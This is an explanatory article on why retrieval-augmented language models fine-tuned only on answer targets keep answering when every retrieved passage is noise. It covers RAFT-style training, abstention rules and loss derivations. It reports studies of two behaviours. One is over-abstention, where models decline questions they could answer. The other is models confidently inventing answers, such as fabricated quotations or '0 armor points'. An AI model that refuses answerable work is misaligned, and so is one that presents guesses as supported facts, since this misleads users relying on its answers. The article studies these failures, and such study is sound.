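# Why language models fine-tuned on retrieved passages answer even when every passage is noise

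## How retrieval-augmented models answer, and when they should not

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights. Those weights stop changing when training ends, and they hold rare facts poorly. Retrieval gives the model recent, specialised or private material without retraining it. But the search may return nothing relevant, and the model must then either answer anyway or abstain, for example with "I don't know".

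Many developers fine-tune their models on questions paired with retrieved passages, some useful and some not, so that the models learn to ignore the useless ones. This retrieval fine-tuning usually makes answers more accurate, but it does not by itself teach a model to abstain. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave two such models questions whose answers were in neither the passages nor the model's own memory, and neither model declined any of them.

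### From question to passages to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into chunks and builds an index over them. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of representing a chunk: by the words it contains, or by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system may rewrite the question before representing it in the same way and picking the chunks that match it best. A second model may then reorder the results. The selected chunks and the question go into a single prompt, from which the language model generates its answer.

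*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a typical system of this kind to test models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The system splits 2,642 wiki pages into 11,612 chunks of at most 1,500 characters. A keyword search and an embedding search each return their best 20 chunks, and each chunk scores 1/(60 + rank) for every list in which it appears. A chunk ranked first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, while a chunk ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores about 0.016. The model receives the five chunks with the highest totals. This ranking measures how closely a chunk resembles the question and doesn't check whether it contains an answer, so the model receives five chunks even when no chunk in the index would help.

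A golden passage is one that contains or directly implies the correct answer. A distractor is a passage in the model's input that does neither, and an all-noise context is a set of only distractors.

### Why the search often finds nothing useful

Sometimes the collection lacks the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gathered one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and found that 18 of the documents did not state the needed fact, even though the collection had been built around the questions. Few organisations have such a collection. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which classifies RAG failures, attributes 12.7% of them to such coverage gaps and notes that these gaps are nearly absent from benchmarks, most of which assume that the answer is somewhere in the collection. The other retrieval failures it lists are passages on the right topic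 that lack the needed fact (9.4%), outdated documents (7.4%) and documents at the wrong level of detail (11.4%).

At other times the collection contains the answer, but the search misses it. In a test on combustion science, *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) found that the retriever missed the right segment in 56.3% of cases, although the collection had only 2,982 segments and held every answer. The Minecraft system missed the source chunk for 9% of its answerable questions, so the miss rate for one collection is a poor guide to the rate for another. Retrieval is especially difficult for questions that call for reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who asks how architecture would develop if gravity were ten times stronger may get passages on ordinary gravity. Fetching more passages lowers the risk of a miss but also brings in more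 distractors.

Some of the strongest current models lose accuracy mainly when the search misses a page they need. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long documents, compares a model's accuracy when given exactly the right pages with its accuracy when given the top three search results. For Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the gap was 1.9 to 4.2 points when the search had found every needed page, and 35 to 39 points when it had missed one. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, lost 25.9 points even when the search had found all the needed pages.

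Misses are also common in the question sets researchers use most. Sun and colleagues fetched three Wikipedia passages for each question in three such sets. Their counts for Meta's Llama-2-7B imply that 35% to 47% of the questions, depending on the set, came with no golden passage.

### Why developers fine-tune on noisy passages

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything before it. Supervised fine-tuning takes an already trained model and a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with a target text, and adjusts the weights so that the target becomes more probable. For a question q, retrieved passages r(q) and a target y of T tokens, training lowers this loss:

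L = − Σ log p(yₜ | q, r(q), y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 … T

Suppose the target is "Steve Burton" and the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The whole target has probability 0.1, and the loss is about 2.3. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, the target's probability rises to 0.72 and the loss falls to about 0.33. The formula has no term for whether the passages support the target or whether the model knew the answer beforehand.

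In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Without passages, it correctly answered Steve Burton. It got the question wrong when given a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper Barrett. Across five question sets, adding the top Google Search result lowered the model's accuracy on two, and adding a randomly chosen passage lowered it on all five. They regard this brittleness as somewhat expected, since ordinary training does not include retrieved passages.

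They first tried a filter, a small model that discarded passages it judged not to support the answer. This prevented the harm from irrelevant passages but also removed useful ones. So they fine-tuned the model instead, on as few as 1,000 questions, pairing each with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability. When given random passages at test time, this model did as well as one fine-tuned without retrieval. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method and supplied the term "distractor" for documents that the model should learn to ignore.

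Yoran and colleagues left out single-hop questions (those that need only one lookup) that a much larger model got wrong, to avoid training their own model to invent answers. But they acknowledged in a footnote that this did not guarantee that the target answer was in either the passage or their model's memory.

### The four knowledge cases

Sun and colleagues give precise definitions of these two places where an answer can lie:

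- Memory: KB_param is the set of questions that the model answers correctly when it receives no passages.
- Retrieval: KB_r is the set of questions for which at least one fetched passage contains the correct answer.
- The system as a whole: KB_rag = KB_param ∪ KB_r, the union of the two.

An ideal system answers every question inside the union and abstains on all others. KB_r covers only what the search returned, so a question whose answer is in a document the search failed to fetch is outside KB_r, just like a question that no document answers.

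Each question then falls into one of four cases. For example, an assistant might search a company's staff handbook. If an employee asks for the date of Christmas Day and the search returns the holiday calendar, the answer is in both memory and passages. If someone asks how many grams make a kilogram and the search returns the rules for posting parcels, which do not say, the question is memory-only. If someone asks how many days of parental leave the company grants and the search finds the right page, the question is passages-only. If someone asks who won yesterday's vote for staff representative and the search returns only the voting procedure, the answer is in neither. *ERA* (2026) calls these cases Known-Gold, Known-Noisy, Unknown-Gold and Unknown-Noisy, respectively.

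Which case applies depends on the question, the model and the search result. About 29% of the questions in the TriviaQA set were within the memory of Llama-2-7B, compared with about 51% for the larger Llama-2-13B. A model can still answer a question inside its boundary incorrectly, because it can overlook a golden passage or a distractor can override an answer in its memory. Before any retrieval fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B correctly answered only 64.1% of the questions inside its boundary.

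In one example of the neither case, Thakur and colleagues asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides in Minecraft (the correct answer is 4). The game's wiki first documented the item in July 2025, but their collection stops in March of that year, so the search returned passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognised and "would provide 0 armor points". Llama 3.3 70B abstained when it had the passages but answered 8 without them. Only a reply that acknowledges missing knowledge counts as abstention here, because an item's absence from sources that predate it is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

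The neither case is less clearly bounded than the definitions suggest. A model that knows how iron tools work can guess how new copper tools work, and will often be right. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on the "unanswerable" Minecraft questions without retrieval, although its training data predate the features in question. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to good guesses from older game rules. They still want the model to abstain, because nothing available to it establishes that the old rules apply to the new features. Sun and colleagues likewise treat even a correct answer in the neither case as behavior to train out of the model.

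### Two rules for when to answer

A developer can build a system to follow either of two rules. Under a strict rule, the system answers only from the passages, so its boundary is KB_r. Under a permissive rule, it can also answer from memory, so its boundary is the union of KB_r and what the model already knows. The table shows what each rule requires in each case and the share of TriviaQA questions that fall into that case for Llama-2-7B, calculated from Sun and colleagues' counts.

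| Where the answer is | Strict rule | Permissive rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | Answer | Answer | 20% |
| Memory only | Abstain | Answer | 10% |
| Passages only | Answer | Answer | 39% |
| Neither | Abstain | Abstain | 32% |

The rules part ways only on memory-only questions, but there the same reply is right under one and wrong under the other. Do Rosario and colleagues scored three commercial RAG products by the strict rule. They put the 18 questions that their documents did not cover to each product three times, and Google's answered on 53 of the 54 occasions, even though its instructions told it to stay with the documents and how to decline. Of those 53 answers, 33 were factually correct. All 53 counted as violations, whereas a permissive scorer would have accepted the 33 and objected only to the other 20. (The study comes from CustomGPT.ai, whose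 own product was among the three, and 18 questions are few.)

The argument for refusing whenever the passages lack the answer is that correct answers from memory and fabricated ones come from the same habit of answering without support. A model's memory is often right about public facts, but it usually doesn't cover a company's private documents, so the model confidently makes up answers about them. Sun and colleagues object that strict refusal discards good answers, including those to 1,978 TriviaQA questions that Llama-2-13B could answer from memory alone. How many good answers are lost depends on the questions. Memory-only cases made up about 18% of TriviaQA for that model, but only about 1% of Natural Questions, another question set, for a smaller model in the same family.

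Anyone comparing published abstention figures has to know which rule each scorer used. Thakur and colleagues, who score by the permissive rule, tried a prompt that told models to answer only from the context and gave them a single retrieved chunk. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% under a prompt that allowed answers from memory. Much of this increase came from models following the prompt, since the chunk was the source of the answer for only 46% of the answerable questions. But Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to follow the strict rule, attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions in the main test, even though the source chunk was among the five passages 91% of the time. Most of its missing answers were therefore over-abstention under either rule, meaning that it declined questions it could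 have answered correctly.

### Always answering and over-relying on context

Always answering and over-relying on context are separate errors, and a model may make either without the other. A model that always answers does so in all four cases, including the one where neither the passages nor its memory holds the answer. A model that over-relies on context lets the passages determine its response even when they are useless and its memory holds the answer.

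Before retrieval fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B always answers but does not rely heavily on context. In tests by Sun and colleagues, it never abstained, and it correctly answered 85.8% of the questions for which it knew the answer but every passage was noise. They call this figure the denoise rate. They produced the opposite pattern by training a model to answer only when the passages held the answer. That model abstained on 77.3% of questions whose answers were in neither its memory nor the passages, but by the permissive rule it relied far too much on its passages. Its denoise rate was only 43.4%, compared with 68.9% for a version trained to consider both its memory and the passages.

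Reducing a model's over-reliance on retrieved passages can therefore leave it still answering every question. Yoran and colleagues require that irrelevant passages not make a robust model perform worse than it would with no passages. On a "neither" question, where neither the model's own knowledge nor the passages supply the answer, the model would have been wrong without passages too, so a wrong answer drawn from noise doesn't count against it by that standard. When Sun and colleagues tested a Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned with this method, its denoise rate was 90.0%, up from 82.1% for the original model, but its abstention rate on neither questions was still zero.

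## How the training examples teach a model always to answer

Yoran and colleagues' model learned to disregard useless passages but not to abstain, because every target in its training examples is an answer. In RAFT, the clearest case of this design, Zhang and colleagues remove the golden passage from some examples but keep the answer as the target.

### The RAFT recipe step by step

Zhang and colleagues compare their method, RAFT, to studying for an open-book exam with the book open. They liken ordinary RAG to taking the exam without studying, and ordinary fine-tuning to studying without opening the book. RAFT requires the developer to know in advance which documents the questions will be about, such as a company's files or a code library's documentation.

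The source code in LlamaIndex's *Raft dataset*, a program that builds training sets according to this recipe, shows the steps in detail:

1. The program splits the documents into chunks.
2. A language model, GPT-4 by default, reads one chunk and writes five questions that the chunk answers. This chunk is the golden passage for those questions.
3. For each question, the program picks a few other chunks at random as distractors.
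4. With probability 1 − P, it replaces the golden passage with another random chunk.
5. It shuffles the chunks and places the question after them. This is the input.
6. GPT-4 writes a worked answer from the golden passage: step-by-step reasoning, with any copied sentences between quotation markers, and then a short final answer. This is the target.

Step 6 takes no account of what happened in step 4. GPT-4 always sees the golden passage when it writes the target, even if the model in training will not. Zhang and colleagues' notation has the same property. With Q for the question, D* for the golden passage, D₁ … Dₖ for the distractors and A* for a worked answer generated from D*, their training set is:

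- for a fraction P of the questions: Q + D* + D₁ + … + Dₖ → A*
- for the remaining 1 − P: Q + D₁ + … + Dₖ → A*

They explain the second line as "compelling the model to memorize answers instead of deriving them from the context". If the model cannot find the answer in its input, it can lower its loss only by storing the answer in its weights.

The program writes each question from a chunk, so every question has an answer somewhere in the collection. The training set therefore contains many simulated search failures but no questions that the documents don't cover, although users ask those too.

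The program also doesn't check that its random distractors lack the answer. *TriageRAG* (2026), which adapts retrieval-augmented models to specialised fields, found that many of its training questions were not specific to their source passage. Another passage may therefore also answer the question, and some examples that seem to contain only noise will contain a usable passage.

Some training sets built this way keep the golden passage in every example. LlamaIndex's program does this unless a developer modifies it, because P defaults to 1 and the routine that runs the whole process never changes it. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024) did the same in *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought*, with four distractors alongside each golden passage. These training sets lack the examples meant to force memorisation, but every target is still an answer.

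### The Oberoi example without its golden passages

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the worked answers with a question that asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. One passage connects the family to the Oberoi Group, and another gives the group's head office as Delhi. Between them is a distractor about a Jakarta hotel run by the Ritz-Carlton company. The worked answer quotes the two Oberoi passages, connects them and concludes with "Delhi".

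Suppose this question falls into the fraction 1 − P. The program removes both Oberoi passages, leaving the passage about the Jakarta hotel and perhaps some other unrelated text. The target stays the same, so it still attributes the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" to "the document", although that sentence is nowhere in the input.

When the model predicts the final answer during training, the quotation is already in its input, so it can copy "Delhi" from there. The first "Delhi", inside the quotation, is harder to predict because the model must complete the quotation without having seen the passage.

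The example is partly useful because it trains the model to give "Jakarta" a low probability even though it is the only city in the passages, and developers want this resistance to distractors. If the model had already learned where the Oberoi Group has its head office, the example also trains it to use that fact. But if it hadn't, the example trains it to name a city without any basis and present the name as a quotation. The target is the same in both cases, so the model can't learn from it to treat them differently.

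A similar mismatch may have harmed a model trained for nuclear reactor exams. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), RAFT scored 2.3 and 2.2 points below plain fine-tuning under two ways of splitting the documents. The model that wrote the worked answers and the model trained on them received passages from different search methods, so the answers could cite evidence missing from the trained model's input. The paper's leading explanation is that such training "associates confident assertion with contexts that do not license it". This remains a hypothesis, because the paper leaves measuring the overlap between the two sets of passages to later work. It also offers two other explanations, one involving the document collection and the other the model's capacity.

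A developer could avoid invented quotations by using only the short answer as the target, but that would lose much of the method's benefit. Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. All three were given documents and distractors at test time. The version fine-tuned without documents matched the reference answer exactly on 27.4% of questions. Training with documents and short targets raised this only to 28.7%, while replacing the short targets with worked answers raised it to 39.5%. Zhang and colleagues also found large gains from worked answers on HotpotQA and three other test sets, though accuracy fell slightly on a fifth. Short targets also would not teach the model to abstain, because a target such as "Delhi" is still an answer.

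### What the noise-only examples achieve

Zhang and colleagues varied P, the percentage of training examples that include the golden passage, on the question sets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The best value depended on the question set, and they list 40%, 60% and 100%. They had expected 100% to be best, because they reasoned that a model learning to read documents should always be given the right one. They conclude that some examples without the golden passage help, and that P = 80% appears to improve performance.

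At test time, however, every question came with its golden passage and four distractors. The results therefore measure how well the model reads when the answer is present. They can't show whether the memorised answers help when the search fails, or whether the model abstains when it should. Keeping the golden passage in 100% of training examples was also among the best settings, so the experiment doesn't establish that removing golden passages is always worthwhile.

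*Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025) provides better evidence for the memorisation argument. In one experiment, all training questions from chapters 4 and 5 of a book included relevant passages, while none from chapters 1–3 did. The resulting model relied only on the supplied context for questions about chapters 4 and 5, but did not show this pattern for chapters 1–3. The paper calls this conditional memorization bias. Training does little to make a model store a fact that its input always supplies. To reduce the bias, the paper proposes writing several answers for each question and randomly assigning each question–answer pair to training with or without relevant context. Each pair has a 40% chance of going without, so the same question can appear both ways.

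*TriageRAG* tested training without such examples in an ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) that changed only the treatment of training examples for which retrieval had failed. Accuracy fell from 68.2 to 61.9 on CS-Bench, from 87.6 to 84.3 in the scientific domain and from 64.8 to 63.7 in the medical domain. Across several training mixtures, models trained with at most 2% of contexts lacking the evidence did no better than the model from the previous training stage. Models trained with at least 10% of such contexts came within a point of the accuracy that the model reached without any passages, or exceeded it.

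Deleting the noise-only examples would be a poor way to fix a model that always answers. A model trained only on helpful passages learns to rely on them, so where the search often misses, it can do worse with retrieval than with no passages at all. Noise-only examples correct this by teaching the model to answer from memory instead. They also teach it always to answer, because every one of them has an answer as its target, even when that answer isn't in the model's memory.

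### The targets in Ret-Robust, RAAT and ChatQA

Sun and colleagues make the same criticism of three related methods. The first, Yoran and colleagues' Ret-Robust, trains the model to give the answer whichever kind of passage it receives.

The second is RAAT, which Fang and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024). It uses three kinds of noise: passages on the right topic that lack the answer, passages on other topics, and passages that contain a false answer. During training, it selects whichever kind the model currently handles worst. A second training task makes the model more aware of noise, but even when it recognises a useless passage, the target for the question is still the correct answer.

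Unlike the other two models, ChatQA (Liu and colleagues, 2024) was trained on a small number of questions whose answer is missing from the supporting text, with target responses that say so. These questions appear in the second stage of its training, which uses conversations and questions with supporting text. The first stage uses general instructions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, ChatQA was the only one of the three models that ever abstained on questions in the neither case, though it did so rarely.

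| Method | Passages in training | Does any target abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Golden passage and distractors, or distractors only | No |
| Zhao and colleagues' version | Always the golden passage and four distractors | No |
| Ret-Robust | One top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage | No |
| RAAT | Passages with the type of noise the model handles worst | No |
| ChatQA | Supporting text, which sometimes lacks the answer | Yes, for a small share |

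The ChatQA targets follow the strict rule, training the model to abstain whenever the text lacks the answer, even if the model can answer from memory. A developer who wants the permissive rule would need to find out which of these questions the model can answer from memory before choosing their targets.

### Why the loss drives abstention towards zero

The effect of answer-only targets follows from the loss. For a given question and set of passages, let a be the total probability that the model gives to replies that abstain. If the target is an answer, the model can give it a probability of at most 1 − a, so the loss on the example is at least −log(1 − a).

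| Probability of abstaining (a) | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 |

If every target in the training set is an answer, any probability a that the model assigns to abstaining adds to its loss. This is true whether the passages are golden or useless, and whether or not the model has learned the answer. The loss is therefore lowest when a is zero for every input.

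The same result follows from a more general property of the loss. Suppose the same input x appears many times in training, and the target is y in a share π(y) of those appearances. If the model gives y the probability p(y), its average loss on x is:

−Σ π(y) log p(y) = H(π) + KL(π ‖ p), with the sum running over all possible replies y

The first term on the right, the entropy of the targets, measures how varied they are, and training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies of the targets. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each reply the probability with which it occurs as a target. A reply that never occurs as a target, such as "I don't know", should therefore get a probability of zero.

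In practice, most inputs appear only once or a few times, so the model learns from how often targets occur across inputs it can't distinguish. Suppose it is trained on questions about where a hundred hotel companies have their head offices, and neither its weights nor the passages contain the answers. It can't predict the city for any particular company, but it can learn that the target always contains a city and that some cities are more common than others. Assigning more probability to a plausible city then lowers its loss, while assigning more to an admission of ignorance raises it.

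Real training does not reach this optimum exactly. The function that produces a language model's probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, and the penalty in the table becomes very small as *a* approaches zero. A short training run may also leave some of an earlier tendency to abstain. But a small remaining probability of abstaining often has no visible effect, because many systems choose the most probable token at each step. If the first token of an abstention has a 2% chance and the first token of an answer has a higher one, such a system will never produce the abstention.

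The derivation is also weaker for inputs unlike those in training. If P = 100%, as in Zhao and colleagues' training set, the model never receives an all-noise context during fine-tuning, so the loss doesn't directly penalise abstaining on one. The training gives the model no example of a reason to abstain, but whether it still answers when every passage is noise depends on how it generalises, which can't be predicted from the formula alone.

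An ablation by Sun and colleagues fits the derivation. Their training set included abstentions, and the model trained on it abstained on 65.0% of "neither" questions. When they removed the "neither" examples, the only ones where abstaining was the preferred reply, the rate fell to zero. However, this test discourages abstention more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning does, because many of the remaining examples listed "I don't know" as a reply to avoid, whereas in RAFT that reply never appears.

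### Why adding "I don't know" can cause over-abstention

The obvious fix is to change the target to "I don't know" wherever the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a developer has 100 training examples in which every passage is noise, and the model knows the answers to 60 of the questions. Those 60 examples keep their answers as targets, and the other 40 get "I don't know".

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can learn to abstain on the 40 and answer the 60. If it can't, it must use the same probability of abstaining, a, for all 100. Leaving aside which answer it gives, its total loss is:

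−60 log(1 − a) − 40 log a

The loss is lowest where 60/(1 − a) = 40/a, which gives a = 0.4. The model learns a 40% chance of abstaining on each question, because 40% of the targets in this indistinguishable group are abstentions. If it samples its replies from these probabilities, it will abstain on about 16 of the 40 unknown questions and about 24 of the 60 known ones, and the latter are over-abstentions. It will also give unsupported answers to the other 24 or so unknown questions.

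The outcome is more abrupt if the model always picks the more probable option. Answering has a probability of 60%, so the model answers all 100 questions, and the 40 corrected targets have no visible effect. With 40 known and 60 unknown questions, it would abstain on all 100. A modest change in the training mixture could therefore turn a model that always answers into one that always abstains, without making it any better at distinguishing known questions from unknown ones.

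Most models will have some signal of which questions they know. Suppose the signal marks 50 of the 60 known questions as familiar, along with 10 of the 40 unknown ones. Of the 60 questions marked familiar, 10 (17%) have "I don't know" as their target. Of the other 40, 30 (75%) do. A system that picks the more probable option will now abstain on 30 of the 40 unknown questions and abstain needlessly on 10 of the 60 known ones. The improvement comes from the signal, which the targets only teach the model to use.

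Repeated training on the same 100 examples can hide over-abstention, because a large enough model can memorise which questions have "I don't know" as their target. Memorising them brings the training loss close to zero but does not teach the model which new questions to answer. The developer therefore has to measure over-abstention on questions kept out of training.

Sun and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off. As they raised the share of "I don't know" targets, their model gave fewer correct answers both to questions it could answer only from memory and to questions it could answer only from the passages. They attribute this mainly to such questions making up less of the training set, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from the model confusing what it knew with what it didn't.

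### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The worry about unknown answers comes from research on fine-tuning without retrieval. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them correctly, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the new facts, it became more likely to give wrong answers to questions it could previously answer correctly.

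Kang and colleagues found, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the targets of the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model gives confident answers to other unfamiliar questions if those targets are confident answers, and tends to express uncertainty if the targets do. Minimizing the loss should produce this behavior when the model can't tell the unfamiliar questions apart.

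RAFT's noise-only examples create this situation in retrieval whenever the model doesn't already know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues treat learning new facts in fine-tuning as a risk, while Zhang and colleagues use it to teach the model its domain. The two views are compatible if fine-tuning covers the facts that users will later ask about. The model may then gain more correct answers inside the domain than it loses elsewhere, but a developer who tests only inside the domain will not see the losses.

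Because a model learns unknown facts more slowly, stopping training early may leave it with the habit of giving worked answers but without many of the facts those answers need. Every training example shows the form of a worked answer, with its reasoning and quotations, but only a few mention the location of a particular company's head office. Training for longer would store more of the facts, but it would also increase the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Neither paper tested RAFT, so it is uncertain how strongly this applies to models that also read passages.

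Yoran and colleagues screened questions with a much larger model, but this is only a partial safeguard because a large model can answer some questions that a small one can't. A closer check would be to ask the model being fine-tuned each question, without passages, before choosing the training target for that question.

Later research on retrieval has mostly focused on getting facts into the model. *Systematic Knowledge Injection* and *TriageRAG* both evaluate their noise-only examples by the resulting accuracy. The paper on reactor exams comes closer to Kang and colleagues' concern. It suggests that training on unsupported targets teaches a model to make unsupported assertions, but it measured a fall in exam scores and did not count invented answers.

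### Where the recipe is sound

RAFT makes sense for a closed domain whose answers a model can memorise. Zhang and colleagues say they care only about questions on the documents the model trained on. They contrast this with other retrieval fine-tuning, where the documents may change between training and use.

RAFT's main results show how much memory can contribute. The table compares RAFT with a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on questions and answers alone and tested both without and with documents. In the last three test sets, the task is to write code that calls a suitable machine-learning model from an online library.

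| Test set | Fine-tuned without documents, tested without | Fine-tuned without documents, tested with | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 59.70 | 71.60 | 73.30 |
| HotpotQA | 6.38 | 4.41 | 35.28 |
| HuggingFace | 61.06 | 42.59 | 74.00 |
| Torch Hub | 84.94 | 82.80 | 84.95 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 86.56 | 60.29 | 86.86 |

On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, the model that saw no documents did about as well as RAFT. It had memorized nearly everything the test required, so a model that falls back on memory after a failed search will usually be right. Documents worsened the performance of the version never trained with them, especially on TensorFlow Hub, and RAFT training removed this harm.

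On HotpotQA, by contrast, the model without documents could rarely answer from memory. It got only 6.38% of the questions right, so a model trained to answer regardless will mostly be guessing when the search fails. The figure may understate what the model knew, since Zhao and colleagues measured 20.0% for a similar version of the same model. Their version of RAFT also beat the model fine-tuned without documents and tested with them by only 12.1 points, compared with 30.9 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But even at 20%, four out of five answers from memory would be wrong.

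Suppose a company trains a model on questions about every page of its staff handbook. If the search then misses the page on parental leave, the model may still recall the right number of days. If the policy has changed since training, the model will give the old number just as confidently. If an employee asks about something the handbook never covered, the model has no memorised answer to recall, but its training examples have taught it no way to reply except with an answer.

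The recipe also assumes the permissive rule. Under the strict rule, a model that receives only the Jakarta passage should abstain, even if it could correctly answer from memory that the Oberoi Group has its head office in Delhi. RAFT trains it to answer, and the quotation in the training target can make an answer from memory look as if it came from the documents. A user who checks the quotation will not find it in the retrieved passages, even when the answer is correct.

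To estimate in advance whether the recipe suits their collection, developers can ask the fine-tuned model new questions without any passages, including some that the documents don't cover. If the model answers the covered questions with high accuracy, answering after a failed search will often help. Its replies to the uncovered questions show how it behaves when it has nothing to recall.

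## How much of the behaviour comes from fine-tuning

Training only on targets that give an answer should push a model's abstention rate towards zero, but it can't lower the rate of a model that already never abstained. To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it, with the same questions and prompt.

### Starting models that never abstained

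Sun and colleagues tested three Llama models and a retrieval fine-tuned counterpart of each on 3,000 questions, each with three Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often each model abstained on "neither" questions. For the last column, they added three worked examples to the prompt, one abstaining on a question outside the model's knowledge boundary and two correctly answering questions inside it.

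| Starting model | Abstention before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned counterpart | Abstention after fine-tuning | With worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | RAAT | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | Ret-Robust | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | ChatQA | 10.2% | 15.1% |

The worked examples had no effect on RAAT or Ret-Robust, whose training targets were all answers. RAAT also stayed at zero with worked examples on HotpotQA and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that such models overfit to their training and keep answering even when the prompt tells them to say "I don't know".

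But the untuned Llama models never abstained either, so these results do not show that fine-tuning removed an ability. Sun and colleagues gave the worked examples only to the fine-tuned models. If the untuned models had received them too, and Llama-2-7B had started to abstain while RAAT did not, that would have shown that the training made the model harder to correct. In the third pair, abstention rose after fine-tuning, which fits ChatQA's training data, where a small share of the targets say that the text lacks the answer. About 28% of ChatQA's abstentions were on questions it should have answered.

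The zeros in the second column may reflect the kind of model tested. Sun and colleagues list the Llamas as base models, which usually means models trained only to predict the next token. Developers normally give such a model further training, called post-training, so that it follows instructions and produces answers people like. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed one model through successive stages of post-training and concludes that models acquire some of their ability to abstain during this training. If the Llamas had not been post-trained, they may never have learned to decline a question.

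The ablation described earlier has a similar limit. When Sun and colleagues removed the "neither" examples from the preference training they used to repair RAAT, abstention fell to zero. The model answered more of the questions inside its boundary correctly (73.3%, up from 63.7%), but its overall accuracy, which counts proper abstentions as correct, fell from 64.1% to 48.2%. The ablation shows that the repair could not produce abstention without examples of it. It cannot show that training on answer-only targets had removed abstention, because RAAT's abstention rate was already zero before the repair.

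### One starting model with different targets

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, provide a cleaner comparison, because their starting model did abstain. They fine-tuned several versions of Qwen-2.5-7B on the same training questions and changed only the passages and the targets:

- Golden only: the passages are all golden, and every target is the correct answer.
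- Golden plus noise: each question comes with golden passages and distractors, and every target is the correct answer.
- Noise only: every passage is a distractor. The target is the correct answer if the model knows it from memory, and "I don't know" otherwise.
- Mixed: the training set combines the golden-plus-noise and noise-only examples.
- R-tuning: the model sees no passages, and the target is "I don't know" for questions it cannot answer correctly.

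They then tested each version on factual questions in Chinese. In the hardest condition, every question came with ten distractors that resembled it in wording or meaning. To decide which questions the model should answer, they sampled its replies without passages and checked how often they were correct. This is the permissive rule, and their figures imply that the model should have answered about half the questions under it.

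When given ten noise passages, the untuned model abstained on 36.3% of questions. The golden-only and golden-plus-noise versions, which were fine-tuned only on examples with an answer as the target, never abstained.

Neither of those two versions had seen an all-noise context during fine-tuning, so this result could not be predicted from the loss alone. In this test, the habit of answering carried over completely to such contexts. A developer who keeps a golden passage in every training example, as Zhao and colleagues did, can't assume that the model will still abstain when the search fails.

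### What the untuned model's abstentions were worth

The table shows the percentage of all test questions with each outcome in the condition with ten noise passages. These percentages follow from the abstention and precision rates that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Version | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Proper abstention | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 10.7 | 53.0 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
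| Golden only | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Golden plus noise | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise only | 33.3 | 24.3 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
| Mixed | 41.0 | 53.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| R-tuning | 8.3 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 34.3 |

Half of the untuned model's abstentions were on questions it could have answered from memory. It abstained on 35.5% of the questions it knew and about 37% of those it didn't, so its abstentions hardly depended on what it knew. They did depend on the passages. It abstained on only 2.7% of questions when given no passages, and when given one golden passage among nine distractors, it never abstained and was right 86.3% of the time. The answer-only targets therefore removed a reaction to useless passages, since the model had shown little awareness of its own ignorance for them to remove.

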